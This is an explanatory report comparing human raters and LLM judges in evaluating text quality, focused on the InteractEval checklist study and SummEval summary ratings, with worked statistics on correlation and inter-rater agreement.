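# Human and LLM judges of text: who is better at judging internal quality, and who at checking a text against its source

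## The criteria, the judges and how they are compared

For a long time, researchers evaluated computer-generated text, such as summaries, translations and answers to questions, with formulas that count the words it shares with a reference text, and by having people read and score it. Since 2023, many have also used a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to score the text. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used LLM judges. Among those from 2025, 46% used LLM judges and 43% used human evaluation. Of the 679 papers with an LLM judge, only 254 compared its verdicts with people's.

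*Think Together and Work Better* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2025) reports experiments with a system called InteractEval. People were better at working out what to look for when judging whether a text is coherent and fluent, while LLMs were better at working out what to look for when judging whether a summary matches its source and includes the source's important points. Whether this supports the broader claim that people are better judges of writing and LLMs are better checkers of facts depends on what "better" means and on what exactly the judges are scoring.

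In an invented example, two systems summarise a news item of three sentences: "Harwick council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane bridge for repairs. The bridge will shut on 3 June and stay shut for eleven weeks. Until it reopens, buses will run along Station Road."

> Summary A: Harwick council has voted to close the Mill Lane bridge for repairs. It will be shut for seven weeks from 3 June, and buses will run along Station Road in the meantime.

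> Summary B: The closure lasts eleven weeks. Buses will run along Station Road. Harwick council voted on Tuesday. The Mill Lane bridge will shut on 3 June for repairs.

Summary A reads well and gets the length of the closure wrong. Everything in Summary B is true to the item, but the reader meets "the closure" before learning what is closing. On a scale from 1 to 5, a careful rater might score them like this:

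| Criterion | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 5 | 2 |
| Fluency | 5 | 5 |
| Consistency | 2 | 5 |
| Relevance | 5 | 4 |

Other raters would give somewhat different scores. One person might take three points off Summary A for one wrong number, and another might take off only one. But someone who had never seen the news item could confidently fill in the first two rows and would have no way to fill in the third.

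### What the criteria mean

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) defined these four criteria for news summaries, and Chu and colleagues adopted its definitions. Coherence is the collective quality of all the sentences, which should have a structure and build on one another rather than form a heap of related facts. Fluency is the quality of individual sentences, which should have no formatting problems, capitalization errors or plainly ungrammatical constructions. Consistency is factual agreement with the source document. Every statement in the summary should follow from it, and raters penalize invented facts. Relevance is the selection of content. The summary should include only the important information, and raters penalize repetition and excess.

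The distinction between the first two rows of the table and the last two already appears in research on human evaluation. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, sorted criteria by three properties, one of which is what the rater has to consult. A rater can assess an output on its own, against the input the system received, or against something outside the system, such as knowledge of the world. The last two assessments differ more often than one might think. If the Harwick newspaper had misprinted the length of the closure, a summary that repeated the misprint would be consistent with its source but false.

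Chu and colleagues divide the criteria into two groups. They put coherence and fluency under "internal quality" and consistency and relevance under "external alignment". In this report, "internal quality" means what a judge can assess from the text alone, and "source-based criteria", a plainer name for external alignment, means what a judge also needs the source to assess.

Chu and colleagues also mention readability as part of internal quality, although SummEval has no score for it. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, tie readability to reading ease, which the Flesch formula and others like it estimate from word and sentence length. Common words, short sentences and simple structure make a text easier to read. Readability differs from fluency in the paper's sense, which is how well a text flows. A string of very short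 sentences with the same structure is highly readable but not at all fluent, and Summary B is a fair example.

Summary B's fluency score of 5 in the table is correct by SummEval's definition, since each of its sentences is grammatical. SummEval's fluency is close to what Belz, Mille and Thomson would call grammaticality. Relevance covers both the choice of important content, which requires the source, and repetition, which is visible without it. The taxonomy accordingly treats freedom from redundancy as a quality of the output in its own right. The two-way split therefore fits consistency better than relevance.

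Belz and colleagues (2020) collected definitions of coherence that had raters score thematic structure, grammar, or relevance to a user's request. Of 468 human evaluations in a survey they drew on, over half did not include a definition of the criterion, and about two thirds did not include the question that raters answered. A result about "fluency" in one study may therefore have little bearing on "fluency" in another.

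### The SummEval ratings

Much of the comparison between human and model judges uses SummEval, a dataset that Fabbri and colleagues released and named after their paper. They picked 100 articles at random from a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail news stories and took the summaries that 16 systems had written of each, 1,600 in all. The systems date from 2017 to 2019 and made errors that current models rarely make.

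Eight people rated every summary on all four criteria, from 1 to 5. Five were crowd workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The other three, the "experts", had written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Raters saw the summaries in random order, five at a time, with the source article visible even when they were scoring fluency. In a second round, the experts reviewed any score that differed from another expert's by more than two points, and this time they could see each other's scores.

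Agreement among the experts was poor at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.71 after the second round. Some of that rise will have come from experts correcting slips and some from experts moving towards each other's ratings, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged. The experts still differed most on relevance and coherence.

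The crowd workers agreed with each other a little more (0.49) than the experts had in their first round, but their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. They also tended to give a summary similar scores on every criterion. For example, one summary contained the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. The high consistency score is right because a repeated word doesn't add any false facts. The crowd workers gave it 2.8 for fluency and 3.2 for consistency.

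### What an LLM judge does

An LLM judge is an LLM that receives criteria or a scoring guide and applies them to a text, usually one that another model wrote. To score Summary A for consistency, a researcher would send the model a single message containing an instruction, the definition of consistency, the 1-to-5 scale, the news item and the summary. The model returns text, which in the simplest case is one digit and sometimes includes reasons. The researcher could leave out the news item when scoring fluency.

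Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, list rankings, labels and choices between two texts as alternatives to scores. In their own study, they had 17 freely downloadable models rate the SummEval summaries on the same four criteria and scale as the human raters. The models were small by current standards, the largest having 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The researchers switched off the randomness with which such models normally pick their words, so asking a model again would not have produced an independent second rating.

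A judge can give consistent scores and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on judging an AI coach for dental hygiene, cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. The same paper notes that when a judge chooses between two texts, the order of presentation can sway the choice. Scoring each text in a separate message avoids this.

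### Measuring agreement

Most comparisons of judges use one of two kinds of statistic. The first, rank correlation, measures how similarly two judges order the same texts. Suppose an expert gives four summaries scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a model gives them 4, 3, 1 and 2. The expert and the model order five of the six possible pairs the same way and disagree only about the last two summaries. Kendall's tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho is calculated from the differences in rank and is 0.8 here. Both statistics range from −1 for reversed orderings to 1 for identical ones.

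The model in this example matched the expert's score exactly only one time in four. Rank correlation does not reflect this, because it does not penalise a judge for being consistently strict. The correlation also depends on what the researcher ranks. Fabbri and colleagues averaged each system's scores and ranked the systems, which is much easier than ranking individual summaries because averaging reduces the effect of mistakes about single texts.

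The second kind is chance-corrected agreement, which suits labels. Suppose a person and a model each sort ten summaries into "supported" and "contains an error", and each flags one summary, but not the same one. They agree on eight out of ten. Two judges who each flagged one summary in ten at random would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it works for more than two raters and for scales on which 5 against 4 is a smaller disagreement than 5 against 1.

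The example is deliberately lopsided because consistency scores in SummEval are too. Most systems average above 4.6 out of 5 on consistency, while average coherence scores range from about 2.3 to 4.2. When nearly every summary gets top marks, how well two judges appear to agree depends on a handful of summaries.

In 70 papers that Yang and colleagues' annotators read by hand, the median correlation between LLM judges and people was near or below 0.4 for both fluency and coherence. The model may be judging badly, or the human scores may be so noisy that no judge could match them, so it helps to know how well the people agreed with each other.

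Even that comparison can mislead. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a question-answering task on which five LLM judges appeared to beat the human raters. The researchers had compared the judges with the average of three people, but the people only with one another. An average is easier to agree with because individual quirks partly cancel out. When the judges were also compared with one person at a time, their advantage disappeared. They agreed with people at 0.418, while people agreed with each other at 0.474.

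### Three meanings of "stronger"

Someone who calls people or models the stronger judges could mean at least three things.

Being a better judge could mean writing better criteria. Before anyone scores Summary A, someone has to think to check whether every number in it matches the source. Chu and colleagues tested this ability. People and LLMs proposed things to check, and an LLM did all the scoring.

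A "better" judge could mean one whose scores are closer to a reference label, the score that a study treats as correct. If the label for Summary A's consistency is 2, a judge who gives it a 2 is better than one who gives it a 4. Nearly all the published evidence on LLM judges uses this definition.

Or they could mean finding more of the real errors, such as eleven weeks having become seven. Most readers would take the word to mean this, but it does not apply to every criterion. Belz and colleagues separate criteria of correctness, for which one can state when an output is as good as it can be, from criteria of goodness, for which one cannot. For example, a summary is fully consistent when it has no unsupported statements, but there is no comparable point at which a text is fully coherent.

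A judge can be strong in one of these ways and weak in another. For example, an editor may write an excellent checklist but, by the fortieth summary, stop checking the numbers against the source.

When a model is judged by how close it comes to a reference label, that label is usually a human score. Suppose the three experts all overlook the seven weeks and give Summary A a 5 for consistency. A model that catches the error and answers 2 is then three points off, while a model that misses it and answers 5 matches the label exactly. This test can show that a model resembles its human raters but not that it is better than they are, because it counts every improvement on their scores as a mistake.

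Some tests measure only how closely a model agrees with human annotators, so they can't show who was right when the two disagreed. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, calls a model "human-like" if its average kappa with the annotators is within one standard deviation of 0.801, the kappa the annotators reach with each other.

The results also depend on whose ratings serve as the correct label. SummEval's crowd workers are very poor judges when measured against its experts, but the experts would look just as poor if the crowd's averages were the label. Some texts may have no single correct label, because the criterion is ambiguous or the raters disagree on principle. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) reports that the usual practice of merging such disagreements into one label can lead researchers to pick a judge that performs as much as 34% worse than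 the one they would have picked by other methods.

Chu and colleagues also took SummEval's human scores as the truth for all four criteria, so their comparison of checklists only measures which checklist brings an LLM's scores closer to the human ones.

How much this matters depends on the criterion. Coherence is largely a matter of how a text strikes its readers, so it makes sense to aim for agreement with readers, and people start with an advantage partly by definition. Consistency doesn't depend on readers' impressions in this way. The figure in the news item is eleven weeks whether or not any rater noticed, and a researcher who deliberately changes the number knows the right answer before anyone scores the text.

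## The InteractEval study: checklists written by people and by models

InteractEval uses an LLM to answer a list of yes/no questions about a text, and turns the share of yeses into a score. It builds on the method in *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), in which the researchers chose the criteria behind the questions themselves. Chu and colleagues suspected that criteria from a single source would be one-sided, so they collected suggestions from both people and LLMs. Their claim that people and LLMs have different strengths was a by-product of the study. In a version of the paper without the essay test described below, they listed as a limitation that they had not explored this difference in depth, because it was not their main focus.

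### From spoken remarks to a checklist

The four experts were a journalist, a doctoral student researching digital and AI journalism, and two university lecturers who teach English writing. For each of the four SummEval criteria, they received the definition and four news articles with summaries, chosen so that the summaries' scores covered different parts of the scale. On a video call, they explained aloud why they thought each summary had its score. Psychologists call this the think-aloud method and use it to find out what people pay attention to during a task. The researchers transcribed the calls and compiled the features the experts mentioned.

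Four LLMs (GPT-4, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same material in a prompt. All four date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than current models. Their instructions were to act as assessors, to say what one should keep in mind when scoring the criterion, and not to focus too much on the particular samples. The people had a slightly different task, since they were explaining particular scores. If their remarks were more specific than the models', the instructions may be part of the reason.

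An LLM from the GPT series then turned the remarks into a checklist, even when all the remarks came from people. It first picked out up to five themes, such as "logical flow", and sorted the remarks under them. It then wrote a key question for each theme, broke that question into more detailed ones, merged duplicates and dropped questions that seemed irrelevant. The researchers did this with five kinds of input: the remarks of one person, of one model, of all four people, of all four models, and of all eight contributors together.

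The published checklists contain questions like these:

| Criterion | Number of questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 11 | "Does the summary avoid spelling errors or typos?" "Does the summary flow smoothly from one idea to the next?" |
| Consistency | 7 | "Are all the important facts in the summary traceable to the source document?" "Does the summary correctly represent the key facts from the source document?" |
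| Relevance | 11 | "Does the summary include all the crucial details from the source text?" "Does the summary avoid unnecessary wordiness or repetition?" |

Some checklist questions belong under a different criterion. The fluency checklist asks whether the summary matches the style of the original and whether it is concise without losing important information. Answering either question requires reading the original. The relevance checklist asks whether the summary has a logical organisation and a clear structure, which are matters of coherence. Because each kind of score reflects both kinds of question, it is harder to use the checklists to compare skill at judging internal quality with skill at judging source-based criteria.

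### From answers to a score

The scoring model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, answers each question with yes or no. The score is the number of yeses divided by the number of questions, times 5. (A summary that fails every question would get 0, although the paper describes the scale as running from 1 to 5. Rank correlations are unaffected.)

Summary A from the invented Harwick example says the bridge closure lasts seven weeks instead of eleven. A strict judge might answer no to five of the seven consistency questions, on the grounds that the summary misstates a key fact, misrepresents the source, makes a statement that doesn't follow from it, introduces a new "fact", and includes a fact that the judge can't trace back to the source. That leaves two yeses and a score of 2/7 × 5, or 1.4. A more lenient judge might say that the summary introduces nothing new, since the article does give a length for the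 closure, and that the wrong figure can be traced back to the right one. That would make four yeses and a score of 2.9.

One wrong number can therefore lower the score by 2.1 or 3.6 points, depending on how the judge reads a few overlapping questions. Checklists make it easy to see where a score came from, but they still require judgement. They also count every question equally, however serious the fault. In CheckEval, Lee and colleagues tried to fix this by learning a weight for each question from a fifth of the SummEval data. With the weights, two of their 12 scoring models did better and the other ten did slightly worse.

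### Results against G-Eval and CheckEval

Chu and colleagues compared InteractEval with two other LLM judges. The first, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) presented in *G-Eval*, has no checklist. The model works out a series of evaluation steps from the definition of the criterion and then fills in a form with a score. The second was CheckEval. In its current version, the researchers write three to five seed questions for each SummEval criterion, and GPT-4o expands them into a list of 23 to 35. For example, a question about whether all the words are spelled correctly leads to one about the spelling of proper nouns. (*Check-Eval*, described in *Check-Eval* (2024), is a different method with nearly the same name. Its checklists mostly consist of key points from one text, which an LLM looks for in another.)

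The table shows Spearman correlations between GPT-4's scores and SummEval's human scores. The researchers calculated the correlation among summaries of each article, then averaged the results across articles.

| Criterion | G-Eval | CheckEval | InteractEval (all eight contributors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.619 | 0.573 | 0.650 |
| Fluency | 0.629 | 0.632 | 0.798 |
| Consistency | 0.664 | 0.706 | 0.783 |
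| Relevance | 0.617 | 0.570 | 0.626 |

InteractEval came first among the three LLM judges on every criterion, by a wide margin on fluency and a tiny one on relevance. UniEval, an older evaluation model that isn't a general-purpose LLM, did slightly better than InteractEval on relevance, at 0.640. InteractEval's lead over the other LLM judges was larger when they used the weaker GPT-3.5 for scoring. On relevance, for example, it reached 0.614, against 0.361 for G-Eval and 0.305 for CheckEval.

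InteractEval's lead over G-Eval on relevance also depends on the statistic. It is 0.009 in Spearman's rho but 0.123 in Kendall's tau (0.587 against 0.464). Ties may explain the difference. Eleven yes/no questions allow only twelve different scores, so many summaries will tie, and the two statistics handle ties differently.

A bigger problem is that Chu and colleagues took their GPT-4 baseline figures for G-Eval and CheckEval from an early version of the CheckEval paper instead of running the methods themselves. That version, like their own study, used a tenth of SummEval. Lee and colleagues later ran both methods on all 1,600 summaries and got much lower correlations. With GPT-4 Turbo as the scoring model, G-Eval averaged 0.51 and CheckEval 0.52, compared with the 0.63 and 0.62 that Chu and colleagues quote. G-Eval's correlation on fluency was 0.39 instead of 0.63.

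GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 are different models, which could explain some of the drop. But Liu and colleagues originally reported 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4 on summarisation, so the small sample probably inflated the figures. Chu and colleagues give no result for InteractEval on the full set. Its 0.798 on fluency may well be inflated in the same way, so it can't be fairly compared with results from all 1,600 summaries.

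### The essay test

Chu and colleagues also tried their method on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by people learning English. Each essay has an overall score and scores for cohesion, conventions, grammar, phraseology, syntax and vocabulary. They recruited a doctoral student in applied linguistics and three lecturers in English writing to provide the human remarks. They ran the test on two different samples, each containing a tenth of the essays.

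With GPT-4 scoring, InteractEval's average Spearman correlation was 0.626 in the first trial and 0.622 in the second. G-Eval's was 0.582 in both trials, and CheckEval's was 0.577 and 0.572. Another method did better only on cohesion, where G-Eval led in the first trial and UniEval in the second, both by less than 0.01. InteractEval's scores were still off by an average of 0.87 points in the first trial and 0.79 in the second, on a five-point scale.

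InteractEval depended more on the scoring model here than it did with summaries. With GPT-3.5, it averaged 0.482 and 0.447, well below UniEval's 0.559 and 0.585.

These results are some evidence that the approach works beyond news summaries, but they have little bearing on whether people and models have different strengths. The essay scores all measure internal quality, since they rate how well the learners write and there is no source document to check against. Chu and colleagues also report essay results only for the combined checklist, not for separate human and LLM checklists.

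### Did people and models really differ?

The main claim comes from comparing checklists based on human remarks with checklists based on LLM remarks. GPT-4 answered the checklist questions in both cases, so the claim is about how well humans and LLMs suggest criteria, not how well they score texts or find errors.

To compare the correlations, Chu and colleagues used Fisher's transformation, which the statistician Ronald Fisher devised because correlations behave awkwardly near their upper limit of 1. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is a much bigger improvement than a rise from 0.10 to 0.15. The transformation, artanh(r) = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), stretches the scale near its ends to allow for this. The usual test then divides the difference between two transformed correlations by its standard error:

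z = (artanh r₁ − artanh r₂) / √(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3))

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts used to compute the two correlations. By convention, a difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen about one time in twenty if there were no real difference. In the table below, a positive z means the human checklist did better.

| Criterion | Four people v. four models: Spearman | Four people v. four models: Kendall | One person v. one model: Spearman | One person v. one model: Kendall |
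|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.565 | 0.866 | 0.441 | 0.393 |
| Fluency | 0.563 | 0.277 | 0.295 | 0.739 |
| Consistency | −0.295 | −0.409 | −0.914 | −0.328 |
| Relevance | −0.456 | −0.455 | −0.324 | 0.937 |

None of the 16 values is even halfway to significance. For the groups of four, the signs fit the claim, with people ahead on the first two criteria and models ahead on the last two. But four coin tosses would produce this pattern one time in sixteen, and Chu and colleagues don't report having predicted it. For single authors, whose results are averages over the four people or the four models, models are ahead on relevance by Spearman's rho, but people are ahead by Kendall's tau.

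These z values can be converted back into differences in correlation if we assume that each correlation comes from 160 summaries, a tenth of SummEval, and is around 0.65. The standard error is then √(2/157), or 0.113. The z for coherence, 0.565, corresponds to a difference of 0.565 × 0.113 = 0.064 on the transformed scale. Near 0.65, one unit on that scale corresponds to 1 − 0.65² = 0.58 units of correlation, so the human checklist was ahead by about 0.04. To be significant, the lead had to be 1.96 × 0.113 × 0.58, or about 0.13. For a lead of 0.04 to be significant in this test, the study would have needed about 1,900 summaries, more than SummEval contains.

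The figure of 160 summaries is an assumption. The published correlations and z-values for the single-model checklists imply about 95 to 165 summaries, depending on the criterion. With 100 summaries, the lead on coherence would be about 0.05 and the threshold about 0.16, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Two of the formula's assumptions also don't quite hold. It is meant for a single correlation across all the summaries, but each correlation here is an average of correlations within articles. It is also meant for correlations from separate sets of texts, but both checklists were applied to the same ones. A test for paired data would probably be more sensitive and might find a difference. So the study gives very little reason to think that people and models differ in how well they suggest criteria, but it doesn't show that they are equally good.

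The differences between individual models were much larger. On consistency, the checklist from GPT-4's remarks had a correlation of 0.738, while the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's remarks had 0.522. On coherence, Claude's checklist had the highest correlation of the four single-model checklists, at 0.632, and Gemini's had the lowest, at 0.453. Claude's checklist therefore did better on coherence than on consistency, the opposite of what the headline claim would suggest. On fluency, Gemini's checklist had the highest correlation of the four, at 0.658.

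GPT-4's remarks produced the best checklists on average. This may be because the remarks were the best, or because GPT-4 was good at answering questions based on its own ideas. Either way, the choice of model seems to matter more than the choice between models and people.

### The gain from combining

The evidence that combining the remarks helps is stronger, though not for every criterion. These are the Spearman z-values for the combined checklist against each group's own, where a positive value favours the combination:

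| Criterion | Combined v. four models | Combined v. four people |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Fluency | 2.23 (significant) | 1.66 |
| Consistency | 2.58 (significant) | 2.88 (significant) |
| Relevance | 1.04 | 1.50 |

The combined checklist did significantly better than both of the others only on consistency. On fluency it beat the models' checklist but did not clearly beat the people's. On coherence it was almost level with the people's checklist, and slightly behind it by Kendall's tau. The significance results are the same throughout with Kendall's tau. In the same test against the baselines, again assuming 160 summaries, InteractEval's lead over the better of G-Eval and CheckEval is significant only on fluency.

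The clearest gain was on consistency. One explanation is that people and models noticed different things, so each group filled gaps in the other's list. If models were simply better than people at thinking of ways to check facts, adding people's ideas shouldn't have helped much.

The combined checklist also appears to draw on eight contributors, while each of the others draws on four. Chu and colleagues found that four contributors did better than one on every criterion by Spearman's rho, for both people and models, although none of the differences was significant. Perhaps eight people or eight models would have done as well as the mixture. A fairer test would compare a checklist from two people and two models with one from four people and one from four models.

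The consistency results give some reason to doubt that this is the full explanation. Going from one contributor to four produced z-values of only 0.39 for models and 1.01 for people. One would normally expect the next four to add less than the first few did, but going from four of one kind to a mixed eight produced z-values of 2.58 and 2.88.

Still, chance could have played a larger part than the z-values suggest, because they account for variation in which summaries were sampled but not in which questions GPT-4 wrote. The results for each group come from a single checklist, and the single-model results show how much checklists can vary. If GPT-4 had rewritten each checklist ten times from the same remarks, it would be much clearer whether the combination is reliably better.

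### What the experts thought of the remarks

Chu and colleagues also asked four experts to compare the human and LLM remarks, labelled A and B, and to answer open questions by email. The researchers looked for themes that at least three of the four mentioned.

On coherence, one expert found the human remarks simpler and easier to quantify, and another said they put more emphasis on clear flow and links between sentences. On fluency, one expert praised the human remarks for their detail, and another found many of the LLM remarks ambiguous and thought some were about consistency. The LLM remarks got better reviews on consistency and relevance. The experts said these remarks explained consistency more fully and gave detailed guidance on spotting invented facts. On relevance, they found the LLM remarks broader and closer to the definition, while some of the human remarks seemed to be about coherence.

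Three of these four experts had helped to produce the human remarks and may have recognised them. The fourth, a linguist who had also researched LLMs, replaced a participant who had withdrawn. If the first three were biased, it was probably towards the human remarks. The experts' praise for the human remarks on coherence and fluency is therefore weak evidence, but their preference for the LLM remarks on consistency and relevance is harder to dismiss.

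A detailed remark isn't necessarily a useful one. The expert who praised the detail of the human remarks on fluency gave as an example a requirement to include at least two questions, but a good news summary rarely contains even one. The models had been instructed not to dwell on particular samples, so it isn't surprising that some of their remarks were more general.

Lee and colleagues had a similar experience with LLM-written criteria. When they had LLMs divide the criteria into subtopics, the results often strayed from SummEval's definitions, for instance by mixing up coherence and fluency, so they used only subtopics that people had selected. This fits the idea that people are better at setting criteria for internal quality, but Lee and colleagues don't report how often the subtopics strayed, and they didn't compare the LLMs with people working under the same conditions.

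### Chu and colleagues' explanations

Chu and colleagues suggest that people did well on internal quality because they think flexibly and have an innate sense of grammar and text structure. They suggest that LLMs did well on source-based criteria because they can take in and remember large amounts of text, which helps when considering a source and a summary together.

They didn't test either explanation, and the second fits the experiment poorly. For each criterion, the contributors read only four news articles and their summaries, which is not a lot for a journalist or a lecturer. GPT-4 later did the hard work of comparing hundreds of statements with their sources, and it did so for every checklist, including the human one. One could test whether the amount of text matters by giving both groups much longer documents and seeing whether the models then do better than the people.

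The researchers measured the variety in each set of remarks by calculating how similar the remarks were in wording and in meaning. People's remarks were more varied than the models' on coherence and fluency, while the models' were more varied on consistency and relevance. Sets with less overlap in wording also tended to produce checklists that agreed better with the human scores, and the combined set was the most varied. Variety is therefore a plausible reason for the success of the combined checklist, but it doesn't explain why people would have more varied ideas about one kind of criterion. The combined set also had eight contributors instead of four, which is likely to make it more varied whoever they are.

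### Later evidence on checklists

Nobody appears to have published a replication of InteractEval. There is more evidence on whether checklists improve LLM judges in general, and some of it is relevant to InteractEval's main claim.

The current version of the CheckEval paper compares CheckEval with G-Eval on the full SummEval dataset, using 12 different scoring models. The average Spearman correlation was 0.48 for CheckEval and 0.40 for G-Eval, but the advantage was very uneven:

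| Criterion | Scoring models (out of 12) that did better with CheckEval than with G-Eval |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 12 |
| Fluency | 11 |
| Consistency | 5 |
| Relevance | 3 |

CheckEval's seed questions, which people wrote, helped far more with internal quality than with source-based criteria. This is what we would expect if Chu and colleagues were right, and it is based on ten times as many summaries as their own comparison. But another possible explanation is that breaking a criterion into small questions helps with vague criteria like coherence, whoever writes the questions, and helps less with consistency, where the judge already knows what to look for. Lee and colleagues didn't test checklists that LLMs had written from scratch, so their results can't show which explanation is right. On QAGS, another summarisation dataset, which covers only factual consistency, CheckEval did better than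 G-Eval with 9 of the 12 models, so the weakness on consistency may be specific to SummEval.

The most obvious benefit of checklists was that different models gave more similar scores. Krippendorff's alpha among the 12 models was 0.48 with CheckEval and 0.09 with G-Eval. Reducing G-Eval's scores to two values, to make the comparison fairer, raised its alpha only to 0.11.

Lee and colleagues also had people answer the checklist questions, which the InteractEval study did not do. Three annotators answered about 25 questions per criterion for each of 20 summaries. Their checklist scores correlated at 0.69 with SummEval's original human scores and at 0.72 to 0.73 with the checklist scores of three large LLMs. On a larger set of 100 summaries, where the annotators answered only the relevance questions, the kappa was 0.53 among the annotators and 0.49 with the three LLMs included. People and models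 thus gave fairly similar answers when given the same questions, although even the people often disagreed with each other on yes or no.

Lee and colleagues point out that neither "yes" nor "no" is an accurate answer when a long text is coherent in its first half and confused in its second. Checklists that depend on people also take work to set up. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) compared several LLM judges on four datasets, but used CheckEval on only the two covered in the original CheckEval study, partly because the method needs human-written seed questions for every criterion. Fully automatic methods avoid this work. *AutoChecklist* (2026) presents a software library that collects several methods for generating checklists with LLMs, and reports that the results agree with human judgements on SummEval.

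*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists tend to help when a judge chooses between two texts and uses checklists selectively. The benefit is less consistent when the judge scores one text at a time, as in InteractEval. In one example, a checklist brought two models' scores closer to the human labels but moved a third model's further away.

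The researchers also examined which individual questions improved agreement with people. Many questions that correlated weakly with human scores nevertheless matched criteria that people had written. This complicates any study that ranks checklists by their correlation with human scores, as Chu and colleagues did. A question may cover something that people say they care about and still correlate weakly with their scores, because the human raters did not apply it consistently.

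## Human and model scores compared on the same summaries

Comparing checklists shows only indirectly who judges which criterion better. Other researchers have had people and models score the same summaries. Most used SummEval, and their results contradict each other.

The models appear best at judging consistency when measured by rank correlation. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score 1,200 summaries from 12 of SummEval's 16 systems. With one prompt, the model gave a one-sentence reason and then a score. With another, used only for GPT-3.5, the model chose among five ready-made descriptions, each with a fixed score. The table shows Spearman correlations with the experts' average scores.

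| Criterion | GPT-3.5, reason first | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | GPT-4, reason first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.388 | 0.424 | 0.427 |
| Consistency | 0.423 | 0.343 | 0.556 |
| Fluency | 0.285 | 0.343 | 0.498 |
| Relevance | 0.448 | 0.384 | 0.448 |

GPT-4's results don't divide neatly between internal quality and source-based criteria. It did best on consistency, as one would expect if models are good at checking a text against its source, but it did better on fluency than on relevance, which also depends on the source. GPT-3.5 did best on relevance with one prompt and on coherence with the other.

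### How well the experts agree with each other

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well SummEval's raters agreed on each criterion. Alpha among the three experts was 0.798 on consistency, 0.588 on fluency and 0.398 on relevance. Among the crowd workers, it was about 0.5 on every criterion. Agreement between experts and crowd workers was highest on relevance, at 0.247.

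Models agree best with experts on consistency, but experts also agree very well with each other on it. Disagreements among experts limit how well a model can correlate with their average. If α is the agreement between single experts, the average of three has a reliability of about R = 3α / (1 + 2α), because some of their individual errors cancel out. A judge who knew the true quality of every summary would then have a correlation of about √R with the experts' average.

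| Criterion | Experts' alpha | Highest possible correlation (√R) | GPT-4's correlation | GPT-4's correlation as a share of the highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.798 | 0.96 | 0.556 | 58% |
| Fluency | 0.588 | 0.90 | 0.498 | 55% |
| Relevance | 0.398 | 0.82 | 0.448 | 55% |

In this calculation, GPT-4's lead on consistency nearly disappears. The calculation assumes that the experts made their errors independently, which isn't quite true, because they revised the scores they disagreed on most after seeing each other's. It also combines figures from slightly different sets of summaries. Even so, GPT-4 may look better at consistency largely because the experts' consistency scores are less noisy.

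Haldar and Hockenmaier also had three freely downloadable models score the summaries: Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 32 billion, and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. Their highest agreement with the experts was 0.726, on consistency, not far below the experts' 0.798. Agreement on fluency was low and sometimes negative.

A model can get a negative alpha just by being stricter than the experts, especially when the experts give nearly every summary the same score. It doesn't have to prefer badly written summaries. Suppose an expert gives every summary a 5 for fluency and a model gives every summary a 4. They disagree every time, while two scores drawn at random from the whole pool would differ only half the time. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of actual to expected disagreement, so here it is 1 − 1/0.5, or −1.

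The models' scores also varied from run to run. Each model scored every summary three times, with the same prompt and the usual randomness in its choice of words. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the three sets of scores agreed fairly well on coherence and consistency but poorly on fluency. On SummaC, a collection of summaries with yes/no labels for factual consistency, alpha between runs was 0.79 for Qwen3 and 0.33 for Llama.

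A majority vote over the three runs raised Qwen3's accuracy on SummaC from 79.4% to 80.6%, with consistent and inconsistent summaries weighted equally. Switching off the randomness made its answers repeatable but didn't improve its accuracy, which was 79.2%. There are no comparable figures for people, because no rater for these datasets was asked to score the same summary twice to see whether the score changed.

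### What a ceiling does to a correlation

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, counted how often the experts and several models gave each score on SummEval. This table shows the percentage of summaries that received a 5.

| Criterion | Experts | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with four scored examples | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 25% | 0% | 19% | 42% |
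| Consistency | 89% | 34% | 66% | 97% |
| Fluency | 88% | 3% | 58% | 37% |
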